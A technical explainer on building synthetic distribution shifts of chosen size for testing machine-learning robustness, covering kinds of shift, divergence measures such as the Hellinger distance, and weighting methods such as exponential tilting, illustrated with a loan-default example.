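# Generating synthetic distribution shifts of controlled size for robustness testing

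## What is a distribution shift, and why would one construct it?

A distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later apply it to. Most machine-learning theory assumes that training data and future data are independent draws from one probability distribution. In practice the distribution changes, and a model that scored well in development may then do badly. Robustness testing is meant to show how badly before it matters. One way to do this is to construct shifted data deliberately, choosing the size of the shift in advance.

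Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, half of which ended in default. Each row holds inputs X (here, only whether the borrower's income was low or higher) and a label Y, which is positive for a default. The rows come from the source distribution, P. Four in ten of the borrowers had a low income. The lender plans to open branches in a poorer district, where it expects six in ten borrowers to have a low income. To learn how the lender's default model will perform there, a tester constructs a shifted distribution, Q, which gives low incomes a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

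The density ratio, w = q/p, is how many times as likely a data point is under Q as under P. For a low-income borrower it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and for a higher-income borrower it is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Weighted by these ratios, the old loans can stand in for loans in the new district, which is why many methods of building a shift use the density ratio.

Weighting is limited by the support of P. The support of a distribution is the set of data points to which it gives positive probability; for continuous inputs, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it as the points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Suppose the new branches also lend to students with no income, and the old records contain no such borrower. Then Q has support outside that of P. Calculating the density ratio for one of these students would mean dividing by zero,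 and no weighting of the old loans will produce such a borrower.

### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into a product in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The product P(X) · P(Y|X) describes drawing a borrower and then an outcome, at the default rate for borrowers of that sort. The product P(Y) · P(X|Y) describes drawing an outcome and then a borrower from among the people with that outcome. Researchers sort shifts by the factor that changes, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does for covariate, label and concept shift, and *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) for conditional shift:

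- Covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y|X) stays fixed.
- Concept shift changes P(Y|X), the relation of label to input. Constructed versions usually leave P(X) alone.
- Label shift changes P(Y), the class frequencies, while P(X|Y) stays fixed.
- Conditional shift changes P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within a class, while P(Y) stays fixed.

Suppose that 75% of the lender's low-income borrowers and a third of its other borrowers defaulted. Each kind of shift below comes from changing one figure by hand.

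| | Low-income share | Default share | Default rate, low income | Default rate, higher income | Low-income share of defaulters | Low-income share of repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | 40% | 50% | 75% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Covariate shift (low-income share set to 60%) | 60% | 58% | 75% | 33% | 77% | 36% |
| Label shift (default share set to 70%) | 48% | 70% | 88% | 54% | 60% | 20% |
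| Concept shift (default rate at higher incomes set to 50%) | 40% | 60% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Conditional shift (low-income share of defaulters set to 80%) | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The tester set one number in each row, and four of the six changed. Some of this is unavoidable because both products equal the same joint distribution, so any change to the joint distribution changes at least one factor in each. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that under label shift P(X) must change along with P(Y), because otherwise the two classes would look exactly alike and there would be nothing to learn. P(Y|X) changes too, so a model whose probabilities were right under P will be wrong after a label shift, even though defaulters look just as they did before.

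*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives a contrasting example. A factory makes two products in equal numbers, each defective one time in ten, and then halves the defect rate of one of them. The mix of products, P(X), stays the same, but the improved product's share of all defects falls from a half to a third. This ordinary event is not a label shift, even though the overall defect rate has fallen, because P(X|Y) has changed.

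These categories can overlap. If the two classes have no inputs in common, a change in class frequencies leaves both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, so it counts as both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring covariate shift to change P(X|Y) as well. Inconsistent naming is a bigger problem. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, but Webb and colleagues list "prior probability shift" as a common name for any change in P(Y|X). Checking which factor a study holds fixed is safer than relying on the name it uses.

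A deeper difficulty is that the old records contain no default rate for students without income, so nobody can say whether P(Y|X) "stayed the same" for them. Chen and Xia prove more generally that where Q reaches beyond the support of P, concept shift, as usually defined, can take arbitrary values. They instead pair points of one distribution with nearby points of the other and compare their labels.

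### Why natural shifts make poor experiments

The easiest way to get shifted data is to use data in which a shift occurred naturally. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful shift in models for tabular data, splits a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which the interest rates and consumer-confidence figures in the data changed abruptly. It also splits American census survey records by state, and states differ in industries and schooling. These are realistic shifts, but there is little reason to think that only one factor shifted in either case. In the bank data, the interest rates used as inputs changed, and people's willingness to accept an offer at a given rate presumably changed too.

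Even a textbook example of one kind of shift can involve another. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift for a model that relies on income. But once everyone earns more, a given income may imply a different credit risk, in which case P(Y|X) has changed too. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) observes that research on adapting models to new data has conventionally treated each kind of shift separately and assumed the others are absent, although conditional and label shifts are ubiquitous in real tasks.

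The size of a natural shift is usually unknown. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, complain that collections of natural shifts give "no sense as to the strength of the shift", and Webb and colleagues doubt that one can often estimate the distributions before and after a shift well enough to measure its size. *TabMF* (2026) measured the severity of nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of shifted tables, by the average accuracy that published models lost between the original and the shifted data. That measure may be good enough for ranking tasks, but it can't show how accuracy depends on the size of a shift, because it defines size by the loss of accuracy.

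Researchers can't rerun a historical shift at a different size, such as the 2008 collapse at half its severity. González and colleagues write that time-stamped datasets in which class frequencies drift naturally are rare and expensive, often provide too few test samples for firm conclusions, and sometimes show only slight drift.

An experiment by González and colleagues shows why constructed shifts are useful. They studied quantification, which here means estimating the share of positive items in an unlabelled batch, using Amazon product reviews. They drew training sets of 5,000 reviews and test samples of 500, and created label shift by varying the positive share in both, in steps of about 0.1 across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. This produced 60,500 test samples for each method. The naive method, which classifies every review and counts the positives, had a mean error of 0.035 when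 the training and test shares were equal, 0.064 when they differed by 0.2, about 0.17 when they differed by 0.5, and over 0.73 when they differed by 1. The best method's mean error stayed below 0.05 throughout. They then constructed covariate and concept shifts from the same source of reviews and found that methods robust to label shift were not necessarily robust to the others, which would have been hard to learn from a natural shift, where everything changes together.

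Constructed shifts are less realistic than natural ones. Critics of this protocol object that it produces class frequencies nobody would meet in practice, and whether results on constructed shifts carry over to natural ones is a separate empirical question.

### Shifting the test set or the training set

The methods come from two older lines of research. One concerns data streams, where rows arrive over time and their distribution may change, which is called concept drift. Webb and colleagues generated streams of 300,000 rows with an abrupt change of specified magnitude after row 100,000, and let various learners keep training after the change. They had to vary the magnitude to find that, with several decision-tree learners, a larger change in P(X) led to a lower final error, apparently because previously rare combinations of inputs became common enough to learn.

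The other line concerns sample selection bias, where the way rows were selected makes a training set unrepresentative. For instance, a lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. If a row's chance of selection depends only on the inputs, the result is covariate shift, a notion that *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces to Shimodaira's work of 2000. A tester can imitate this process by selecting rows deliberately.

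The tester must then choose where to put the shift. One option is to train the model once on data from P and score it on test sets from Q. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) builds a shifted test set this way, drawing rows from held-out data and keeping only some of them, so that chosen inputs follow the shifted distribution. This design takes little compute and suits the lender, who has one model and wants to know how it will do in the new district.

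A change in accuracy after a shift reflects both how hard the new data are to predict and how poorly the model fits them. For example, the crude rule "low income means default, higher income means repayment" is right 70% of the time on the original loans. After the covariate shift in the table, it is right 72% of the time, only because low-income borrowers are easier to predict. After the label shift, it is right 66% of the time, while predicting default for everyone would now be right 70% of the time. To separate the two effects, the tester needs the score of a model trained on Q.

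Alternatively, the tester can bias the training set and leave the test set unchanged. Every model is then scored on the same test rows, so a difference in scores cannot come from a difference in test difficulty. This design tests a training method rather than a trained model, and it can show which properties of the training data matter. Friedman and Chowers, who produce images with a generative model, similarly varied the training set of a small image classifier, though they scored it on shifted test sets. Doubling the number of training images made practically no difference to robustness, but training on images from the generator's whole range eliminated the drop in accuracy.

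This approach requires training a new model for every point on the curve, and each result is partly due to chance in the training run. González and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten training sets for this reason. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) shift the training and test data together by re-splitting one collection of driving scenes. They typically withhold from training the 15% of scenes that rank highest on some trait, such as relevance to safety, and test on those. They trained each model once per split and attribute all reported differences to the shift. That seems too strong, since a single run doesn't show how much the results would vary without any shift.

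### Knob and size

To construct a shift, one sets a parameter such as an angle, a noise level, or a coefficient in a weighting formula. The size of the shift is a separate quantity, a distance between P and Q, and many studies control the parameter without measuring that distance.

In their main experiments, Friedman and Chowers control the shift with an angle or a radius in latent space, the space of random codes that their generator turns into images. They define the intensity of a shift as the fraction of the shifted support that lies outside the training support. Nobody can compute this fraction exactly for images, so they instead use the average distance from each shifted image to its nearest training image, and find that accuracy falls roughly linearly as that distance grows. This distance is at least measured between images, while an angle of 30 degrees has no meaning outside their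 generator.

The percentile in *ControlledShifts* is also adjustable, but it controls how many scenes are withheld, not how far they are from the training scenes. Navarro and colleagues split the scenes at a threshold on a chosen trait, so the training and test scenes share no values of that trait. The Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, is therefore 1 on that trait wherever the threshold is set.

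Even the difference in class frequencies, which González and colleagues report, is only a rough measure of a shift's size. Raising the share of positives from 50% to 60% and raising it from 90% to 100% are both changes of 0.1, but the second removes the negative class entirely. The Hellinger distance is about 0.07 for the first shift and 0.23 for the second.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, most clearly separate the strength setting from the size of the shift it produces. They weight rows by an exponential function of a score, with a coefficient τ for the strength, and search for the τ at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, equals 0.1. In a balanced two-class dataset, this moves the classes from 50/50 to about 72/28. Rescaling the scores changes the τ needed but not the target divergence. Li and colleagues wanted varied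 data for pretraining a model, but a robustness tester could use the same procedure unchanged.

A knob is enough to rank several finished models on one dataset, because all of them are tested on the same Q. Comparing a label shift with a covariate shift, or one dataset with another, requires shifts of the same size. For the lender's 10,000 loans, suppose that size is a Hellinger distance of 0.2. Any of the four kinds of shift can reach this distance, each with a different Q.

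## How is the size of a shift measured?

A measure of shift size gives a single number for two distributions, P and Q, that is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Many such measures exist, and they can rank two shifts differently. The Hellinger distance suits constructed shifts because it stays finite however the tester changes the data. It is also easy to calculate when only P(X) or only P(Y) changes by design, though it is much harder to estimate from data alone.

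### The Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance H compares the square roots of the two densities, p and q:

H² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² = 1 − ∫ √(pq)

Expanding the square gives the second form, since p and q each integrate to 1. The integral of √(pq) is the affinity, which falls from 1 to 0 as H rises from 0 to 1. For categorical data, sums replace the integrals.

In the lender's covariate shift, the share of low-income borrowers rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The affinity is √(0.4 × 0.6) + √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.980, so H² = 0.020 and H = 0.14. A distance of 0.2 requires a larger shift, with an affinity of 0.96, even though this one already moves a fifth of all borrowers from one income group to the other.

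Webb and colleagues used the Hellinger distance in their case study because it is a metric. The distance from P to Q equals the distance from Q to P, and it is never greater than the distance from P to a third distribution plus the distance from there to Q. Two successive steps of 0.2 therefore end at most 0.4 from the source. Webb and colleagues admit that nobody has settled which properties a measure of drift should have, but these two are convenient for building a series of growing shifts.

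Authors define the Hellinger distance differently, and the differences are large enough to invalidate a comparison. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, include the factor ½, as above. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, leave it out, so their distance runs from 0 to √2, and they note that other texts call the square the "Hellinger distance". The size of the lender's covariate shift is therefore 0.14 with the ½ and 0.20 without it, or 0.02 and 0.04 if the author reports the square. A tester who copies a target of 0.2 from a publication should first check which of these four quantities it refers to.

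### What the other measures respond to

Total variation (TV), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the chi-square divergence and H² are all f-divergences. Each is the average of some function of the density ratio w = q/p over the source distribution. The Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also depend on how far apart the data points are.

| Measure | What it computes | Range | Value without common support |
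|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | average of ½(√w − 1)² | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | half the average gap between w and 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence of Q from P | average of w ln w | 0 to infinity | infinite |
| Chi-square divergence of Q from P | average of (w − 1)² | 0 to infinity | infinite |
| Wasserstein distance | least average distance that probability must travel to turn P into Q | 0 to the greatest distance between two data points | finite if the data have a bounded range; grows with the gap |
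| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | similarity within each distribution compared with similarity across them | 0 to √2 | finite; depends on the kernel |

These averages cover only points that P can produce. If Q also puts probability m on points that P cannot produce, those points add m/2 to both the squared Hellinger distance and the total variation, and they make the KL and chi-square divergences infinite.

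Total variation, the simplest measure to interpret, is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. In the lender's covariate shift, the event with the largest difference is "the borrower has a low income", and the total variation is 0.2. "The model is wrong" is also an event, so a fixed model's error rate cannot change by more than the total variation.

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of ln w over data from Q, so it gives most weight to points that have become much more likely. It is not symmetric. For the lender's label shift, from a 50% to a 70% default share, it is 0.082 from P to Q and 0.087 in the other direction. The chi-square divergence is the variance of w over the source data, and a few very large ratios can dominate it. For the same shift, it is 0.16 in one direction and 0.19 in the other. Gibbs and Su warn that authors disagree about the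 order of its arguments and that some take its square root.

Suppose that one borrower in 1,000 at the new branches is a student without income, a group missing from the old records, and that the rest are distributed as before. The total variation is 0.001 and the Hellinger distance is 0.022. The KL and chi-square divergences of Q from P are infinite, as they would be if every borrower were such a student. Swapping the arguments makes both divergences finite here, but not if Q also drops a group that P contains. For this reason, Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, prefers the Hellinger distance to the KL divergence for data that may include a few atypical points.

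No f-divergence depends on how far apart the data points are. If incomes are recorded in whole euros, adding 50 cents to each one leaves no values in common with the old data, so the Hellinger distance H is 1. Adding 50,000 euros and 50 cents also gives H = 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 in the first case and 50,000.5 in the second, which is much closer to what a lender would mean by the size of the change. The Wasserstein distance would also have distinguished among the driving-scene splits of Navarro and colleagues, all of which have H = 1 on the chosen trait.

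But the Wasserstein distance requires a distance between data points, and there is no natural choice for a table that mixes incomes, ages and postcodes. The units matter too. For income alone, switching from dollars to cents multiplies the result by 100. Rare, distant points can also have a large effect. Gibbs and Su give an example from the mathematician Richard Dudley, in which a distribution puts probability 1/n at n and the rest at 0. Compared with a distribution entirely at 0, its total variation distance is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows, but its Wasserstein distance is always 1.

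The MMD replaces distance with a similarity score, the kernel k. Let X and X′ be independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q. Then

MMD² = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2 E[k(X,Y)]

If the distributions coincide, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Each average is easy to estimate from samples, without estimating a density. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, describe the MMD as suitable for smooth differences between distributions but say it may miss subtle or local ones. They also note that tests based on it depend heavily on the kernel and on its bandwidth, the distance over which two points still count as similar.

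### How the measures constrain one another

The Hellinger distance limits total variation on both sides:

H² ≤ TV ≤ H√(2 − H²)

When the Hellinger distance H is 0.2, total variation lies between 0.04 and 0.28, and real shifts occur at both ends of that range. If the share of low-income borrowers rises from 36% to 64%, H is 0.2 and total variation is 0.28. If a group making up 4% of borrowers disappears and an entirely new group of the same size replaces it, H is still 0.2, but total variation is 0.04.

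Hellinger distance and total variation can therefore rank the same two shifts differently. Replacing 5% of the borrowers in that way gives H = 0.22 and total variation of 0.05, while the original covariate shift, from 40% to 60%, gives H = 0.14 and total variation of 0.2.

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence lies between two other quantities:

−2 ln(1 − H²) ≤ KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-square divergence. It also limits total variation, through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). Li and colleagues' target of KL = 0.1 therefore permits a total variation of at most 0.224, and the move from 50/50 to 72/28 that they obtain in a balanced dataset nearly reaches it, at 0.22. Its Hellinger distance is 0.16. No such conversion works in reverse for every shift. A Hellinger distance of 0.2 guarantees a KL divergence of at least 0.082 but puts no upper limit on it.

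### Pure shifts have the size of the factor that changed

The Hellinger distance between joint distributions looks hard to calculate, because it involves every input and the label together. For a pure label shift most of that difficulty cancels. Let r(x|y) be the density of inputs within class y, which is the same under P and Q. The affinity is

Σ_y ∫ √(p(y) r(x|y) · q(y) r(x|y)) dx = Σ_y √(p(y) q(y)) ∫ r(x|y) dx = Σ_y √(p(y) q(y))

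because r(x|y) integrates to 1. Only the class frequencies remain. The same argument with the roles of X and Y exchanged shows that under pure covariate shift the joint distance equals the distance between the two input distributions. Weber and colleagues use both results. Total variation, KL and chi-square reduce in the same way, since the density ratio depends only on the factor that changed.

For concept shift and conditional shift, the joint affinity is instead an average of the affinities between the old and new conditional distributions. The four shifts constructed earlier from the loan data have these sizes:

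| | H, inputs and label jointly | H, inputs alone | H, label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (low-income share 40% to 60%) | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| Label shift (default share 50% to 70%) | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.145 |
| Concept shift (default rate at higher incomes 33% to 50%) | 0.093 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Conditional shift (low-income share of defaulters 60% to 80%) | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0 |

In each row, neither the distance for the inputs alone nor the distance for the label alone exceeds the joint distance. This holds in general, because discarding a column or merging categories can lower the Hellinger distance but never raise it. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) gives a short proof. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the affinity of a merged category is at least the sum of the two separate affinities, and a larger affinity means a smaller distance.

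A lender who watched only the incomes of new applicants would find a distance of 0.057 for a label shift whose full size is 0.145, and a distance of zero for the concept shift. Webb and colleagues recommend measuring the shift separately in the joint distribution, both marginals and both conditionals. This takes little work for a constructed shift, and it confirms that the factor meant to stay fixed did so.

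### Moving a normal distribution

Continuous inputs call for an example with a formula. Take a feature that follows the standard normal distribution N(0,1), and shift its mean by β to obtain N(β,1). The product of the two densities is

p(x) q(x) = (1/2π) exp(−[x² + (x − β)²]/2)

Completing the square turns x² + (x − β)² into 2(x − β/2)² + β²/2. After taking the square root, what is left is a normal density centred halfway between the two means, multiplied by exp(−β²/8). The density integrates to 1, so the affinity is exp(−β²/8), and

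H² = 1 − exp(−β²/8)

Setting the Hellinger distance H to 0.2 gives β = √(−8 ln 0.96), or about 0.57, which means the mean of one normal feature moves by a little over half a standard deviation. The two bell curves still overlap so much that, when a single value is equally likely to come from either, even the best method of guessing its origin is wrong about 39% of the time.

Moving the mean twice as far, by 1.14, gives H = 0.39, just under the limit of 0.4 that the triangle inequality sets for two steps of 0.2. The squared distance rises from 0.04 to 0.15, which exceeds the corresponding limit of 0.08, so H² violates the triangle inequality and is not a metric.

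In this family, each measure can be converted into the others because they are all increasing functions of β. Weber and colleagues used this to compare their own guarantees, stated in Hellinger distance, with older ones stated in Wasserstein distance. They built a synthetic dataset from normal distributions and shifted it by a fixed vector. No such conversion exists for shifts of other shapes.

The MMD also depends on the kernel and its bandwidth. For the shift of β = 0.57, a Gaussian kernel gives an MMD of 0.10 at bandwidth 0.1, 0.25 at bandwidth 1, and 0.06 at bandwidth 10. A target such as "MMD = 0.2" therefore means little unless the kernel and bandwidth are specified.

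### Many features inflate the number

When features are independent, their joint affinity is the product of their individual affinities. Gibbs and Su state this rule for two components, and it extends to any number. Suppose a table has 50 independent normal features and the tester moves each mean by 0.57, which gives each feature a shift of H = 0.2 and an affinity of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The joint affinity is then 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13, and the joint Hellinger distance is √(1 − 0.13), or about 0.93.

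| | One feature | 50 independent features |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence | 0.16 | 8.2 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.39 | about 12 million |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.57 | 4.0 |

The figure of 0.93 is correct. The evidence from 50 slightly shifted features adds up, so someone who sees a whole row can guess which distribution it came from with an error of about 2%. But for a model that uses only three of the features, the distance is √(1 − 0.96³), or 0.34, and shifts in the other 47 do not harm the model.

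If a tester spreads a shift evenly over 50 features and holds the joint distance at 0.2, each mean can move by only 0.08 standard deviations, which is barely visible in any single column. If only one feature shifts, its mean can move by 0.57 standard deviations for the same joint distance.

Dependence between features also changes the joint distance. If all 50 columns are copies of one feature, the distance is 0.2, because the copies add no information. Correlated columns can give any distance between 0.2 and 0.93, and some patterns of negative correlation push it higher. The features do not affect the size of a pure label shift, however. Raising the default share from 50% to 70% is a shift of size 0.145 whether the lender records one fact about each borrower or 500.

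A single joint distance is a poor basis for comparing datasets. Suppose one model loses two points of accuracy at a joint distance of H = 0.2 on a table with five columns, and another loses two points at the same distance on a table with 500. If the testers spread both shifts evenly over independent columns, each column moved ten times as far in the small table as in the large one, so the equal losses do not show that the models are equally robust. The comparison would be more useful if the testers also reported which columns moved and how far each one moved, or if they restricted the shift to a few named columns in both tables.

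### Estimating the distance from samples

So far both distributions have been known. A tester often has only two sets of rows, such as the old loans and the first loans from the new district, and wants to estimate the distance between the distributions they were drawn from.

The Hellinger distance can't measure a shift in continuous inputs if each sample is treated as a distribution that gives equal probability to each of its rows. A sample of n rows then puts all its probability on n points, and a continuous distribution gives those points a probability of zero. Weber and colleagues point out that the distance between the sample and the distribution is therefore 1, even if the sample came from that distribution. Two samples from the same continuous distribution are also at distance 1 from each other, because they share no exact values.

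Grouping values into bins restores the overlap, but coarse bins hide part of the shift. If the tester records only whether the normal feature in the earlier example is above or below zero, the distance falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Finer bins bring the true binned distance closer to 0.20, but each bin then holds few rows, and chance differences between the samples look like a shift. For two samples of n rows from the same distribution and k well-filled bins, the squared Hellinger distance between the histograms averages about (k − 1)/(4n). Cutting two features into 40 intervals each gives 1,600 bins, so the histograms of two 10,000-row samples will be about 0.2 apart even though the true distance is zero. With 50 features, even two intervals per feature produce about 10¹⁵ bins, nearly all of them empty. Ribero and colleagues say such partition methods tend to do poorly in high dimensions.

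Another method estimates the density ratio directly and calculates the divergence from it. Ribero and colleagues do this for any f-divergence by fitting the ratio on one part of the data with a kernel method and calculating the divergence on the other part. They use a formula in which the true divergence is the maximum of an expression over all functions of the data. The function that reaches this maximum depends on the true ratio, so an imperfect estimate of the ratio makes the result on fresh data too low on average. Regularisation keeps the estimated ratio stable, but increasing it pulls the ratio towards 1, which would mean no shift.

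They prove that the estimate converges to the true divergence, but the guaranteed speed is slow. If N rows from each sample go into fitting the ratio, that part of the error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−(θ − 1)/(2(θ + 1)))

where θ, between 1 and 2, describes how smooth the difference between the distributions is. In the best case, θ = 2, the exponent is −1/6, and halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as many rows. At θ = 1.5 it takes about 1,000 times as many. These are upper limits, and the error may fall faster in practice. For smooth divergences such as the squared Hellinger distance, the basic theorem also assumes that the density ratio stays between two positive constants. That excludes any shift which adds or removes part of the support, although the assumption can be relaxed at some cost to the guarantee.

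In 2022, Weber and colleagues called estimating such distances from realistic data "largely an open problem". Ribero and colleagues don't solve this problem. They mainly aim to test whether two samples differ at all, which is easier than measuring how much they differ, and no single divergence gave the best test in all their experiments.

Label shift is the exception, because its size depends only on the class frequencies. If the new data have labels, counting them is enough. If not, Lecestre shows how to estimate the new frequencies by maximum likelihood from the inputs alone, using either the input distribution of each class or a model that predicts class probabilities. The method assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed and that no mixture of some classes can be mistaken for a mixture of the others. Lecestre also derives a lower limit on how much the input distribution must change when the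 class frequencies change, and this limit shrinks as the classes become more alike. In the loan data, 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have low incomes, and the limit for a rise in defaults from 50% to 70% is 0.0566, almost exactly the 0.057 in the table of shifts. If the two groups had nearly the same incomes, the same rise in defaults would barely change the distribution of incomes.

### When the tester knows the size in advance

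Testers who construct a shift themselves can often calculate its size instead of estimating it. If they create a label shift by setting the class frequencies, they can find its size with a simple sum over the classes, however complicated the inputs are. When a simulator draws the data from normal distributions, they can use a formula to calculate the distance between the original and shifted distributions.

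Mixing is another way, even for images, whose densities nobody can write down. Weber and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour, green or red, indicates whether the digit is below five. In the test data they reversed the colours, so that the two distributions have no common support. They then made a mixture with a share γ from the original data and the rest from the reversed data. The affinity between the original and the mixture is √γ, so H = √(1 − √γ). For H = 0.2, γ must be 0.9216, so reversing the colours in 7.84% of the data gives exactly this distance, without any need to estimate a density of pixels. The formula holds only if the two distributions don't overlap. If some of the added data could also have come from P, the true distance would be smaller.

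The tester can get similar control over a table by weighting its rows. If the tester chooses the density ratio w, for instance by exponential tilting, then H² is 1 minus the average of √w over the source distribution. With 10,000 source rows and H = 0.2, the standard error of that average is about 0.003, which leaves an uncertainty in H of about 0.007. This uncertainty disappears if the tester treats the 10,000 rows as the source distribution and reweights them, because both distributions then have the same finite support and the distance between them is a plain sum. That sum is the distance from the lender's table, and it only approximates the distance from the population of borrowers the table represents.

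If a tester instead adds 1,000 euros to every income or blurs every photograph, the Hellinger distance depends on the source density, which is unknown. The tester must then estimate the size, as with a natural shift, and should report the estimate with the method, the bins or kernel, and the distance the same method gives between two random halves of the source data, where the true distance is zero.

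## How are sampling weights chosen to give a shift of the wanted size?

The tester shifts the lender's table by giving each row a weight w, the density ratio. The weights must be non-negative and average 1 over the source distribution so that Q is a probability distribution. The average of √w is the affinity, so Q lies at a Hellinger distance of 0.2 exactly when √w averages 0.96. With 10,000 rows, the two averages give two equations in 10,000 unknowns, which many sets of weights satisfy. Testers therefore choose a family of weights with one adjustable number and solve for that number.

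### Label shift with two classes

In a label shift all rows of a class get the same weight, and the adjustable number is the new share of positives, π. Half of the lender's loans ended in default, so a distance of 0.2 requires

√(0.5π) + √(0.5(1 − π)) = 0.96

Squaring both sides gives 0.5 + √(π(1 − π)) = 0.9216, so π(1 − π) = 0.4216² = 0.1777. The solutions are π = 0.7688 and π = 0.2312, so the shifted table should contain either 76.9% or 23.1% defaults. In the first case, each default gets a weight of 0.7688/0.5 = 1.54 and each repaid loan a weight of 0.46. The square roots of these weights are 1.24 and 0.68, which average 0.96, as required.

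For any source share p and affinity A, the same steps lead to

√π = A√p ± √(1 − A²) · √(1 − p)

With A = 0.96, the factor √(1 − A²) is 0.28.

| Share of positives in the source | Raised by H = 0.2 | Lowered by H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 32.4% | 0.14% |
| 5% | 23.8% | impossible |
| 1% | 14.0% | impossible |

The two impossible cases arise because a class's share can't fall below zero. Removing a class with share m leaves an affinity of √(1 − m), so removing a class that makes up less than 7.84% of the source can't produce a distance of 0.2. For example, deleting every default from a loan book with 5% defaults gives only H = 0.16. When p is this small, taking the minus sign in the formula makes the right-hand side negative, and squaring it would give a plausible but wrong share.

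### More than two classes

With ten classes there are infinitely many sets of class frequencies at distance 0.2, so the tester has to pick some of them. Testers commonly draw random class frequencies from the Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. In its simplest form it has one parameter, α. At α = 1 all lists are equally likely. Smaller values make lists dominated by a few classes more likely, and larger values make nearly equal frequencies more likely.

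*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) prints one draw of ten class frequencies for each of six values of α. If the source has ten equal classes, their Hellinger distances from it work out as follows:

| α | Largest class in the draw | Distance from ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.12 |
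| 10 | 13% | 0.08 |

The distances fall as α rises, but α sets only their typical size. At about α = 2.7 the typical distance is 0.2, yet only about one draw in six lands between 0.19 and 0.21. α also controls closeness to equal frequencies, which means closeness to the source only if the source is balanced. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) trains its classifier on long-tailed data, with a few common classes and many rare ones, and draws some of its test frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution. In a design like this, a large α can mean a large shift. For example, a source with a 90/10 split is 0.32 away from the 50/50 split that draws approach when α is large.

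The remedy is to calculate the distance of each draw and keep the draws at the wanted distance. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random class distributions for a ten-class image dataset and a dataset of restaurant and shop reviews by thinning out classes, deleting some and adding unseen ones. They then calculated the distance and classification error for each distribution. They point out that such sampling is difficult for datasets with many classes. One reason is that random draws become too similar. With 1,000 classes and α = 1, nearly every draw lies between 0.32 and 0.36 from equal frequencies, so a tester is very unlikely to get one at 0.2.

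The tester can take any draw that lies too far away and average it with the source frequencies, which is faster than waiting for a draw at the target distance. The distance grows steadily with the draw's weight in the average, so some weight gives the target distance. The α = 1 draw in the table, at distance 0.42, needs a weight of almost exactly one half. Averaging it with ten equal classes gives a distance of 0.20 and reduces its largest class from 46% to 28%.

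### Exponential tilting

Inputs usually take too many values for the tester to set each frequency separately. Exponential tilting reduces the problem to one number again. The tester chooses a score s, which can be any function of a row, and a strength τ, and gives row i the weight

w_i = exp(τ s_i) / Z(τ)

where Z(τ) is the average of exp(τs) over the source rows. At τ = 0 every weight is 1 and nothing shifts. A positive τ favours rows with high scores and a negative τ rows with low ones. Of all distributions with a given average score, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from P, so tilting moves the score and disturbs the rest of the table as little as possible, in that sense.

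Two of the earlier shifts are also tilts. If s is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, τ = 1.20 raises the default share from 50% to 76.9%. If s is the value x of a standard normal feature, tilting moves its mean by exactly τ, and τ = 0.57 gives H = 0.2. Most scores in a real table have no such formula, so the tester has to search for τ. The search is reliable only if a larger τ always produces a larger shift.

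For the KL divergence this takes two lines. The logarithm of w is τs − ln Z(τ), and its average under Q is the divergence:

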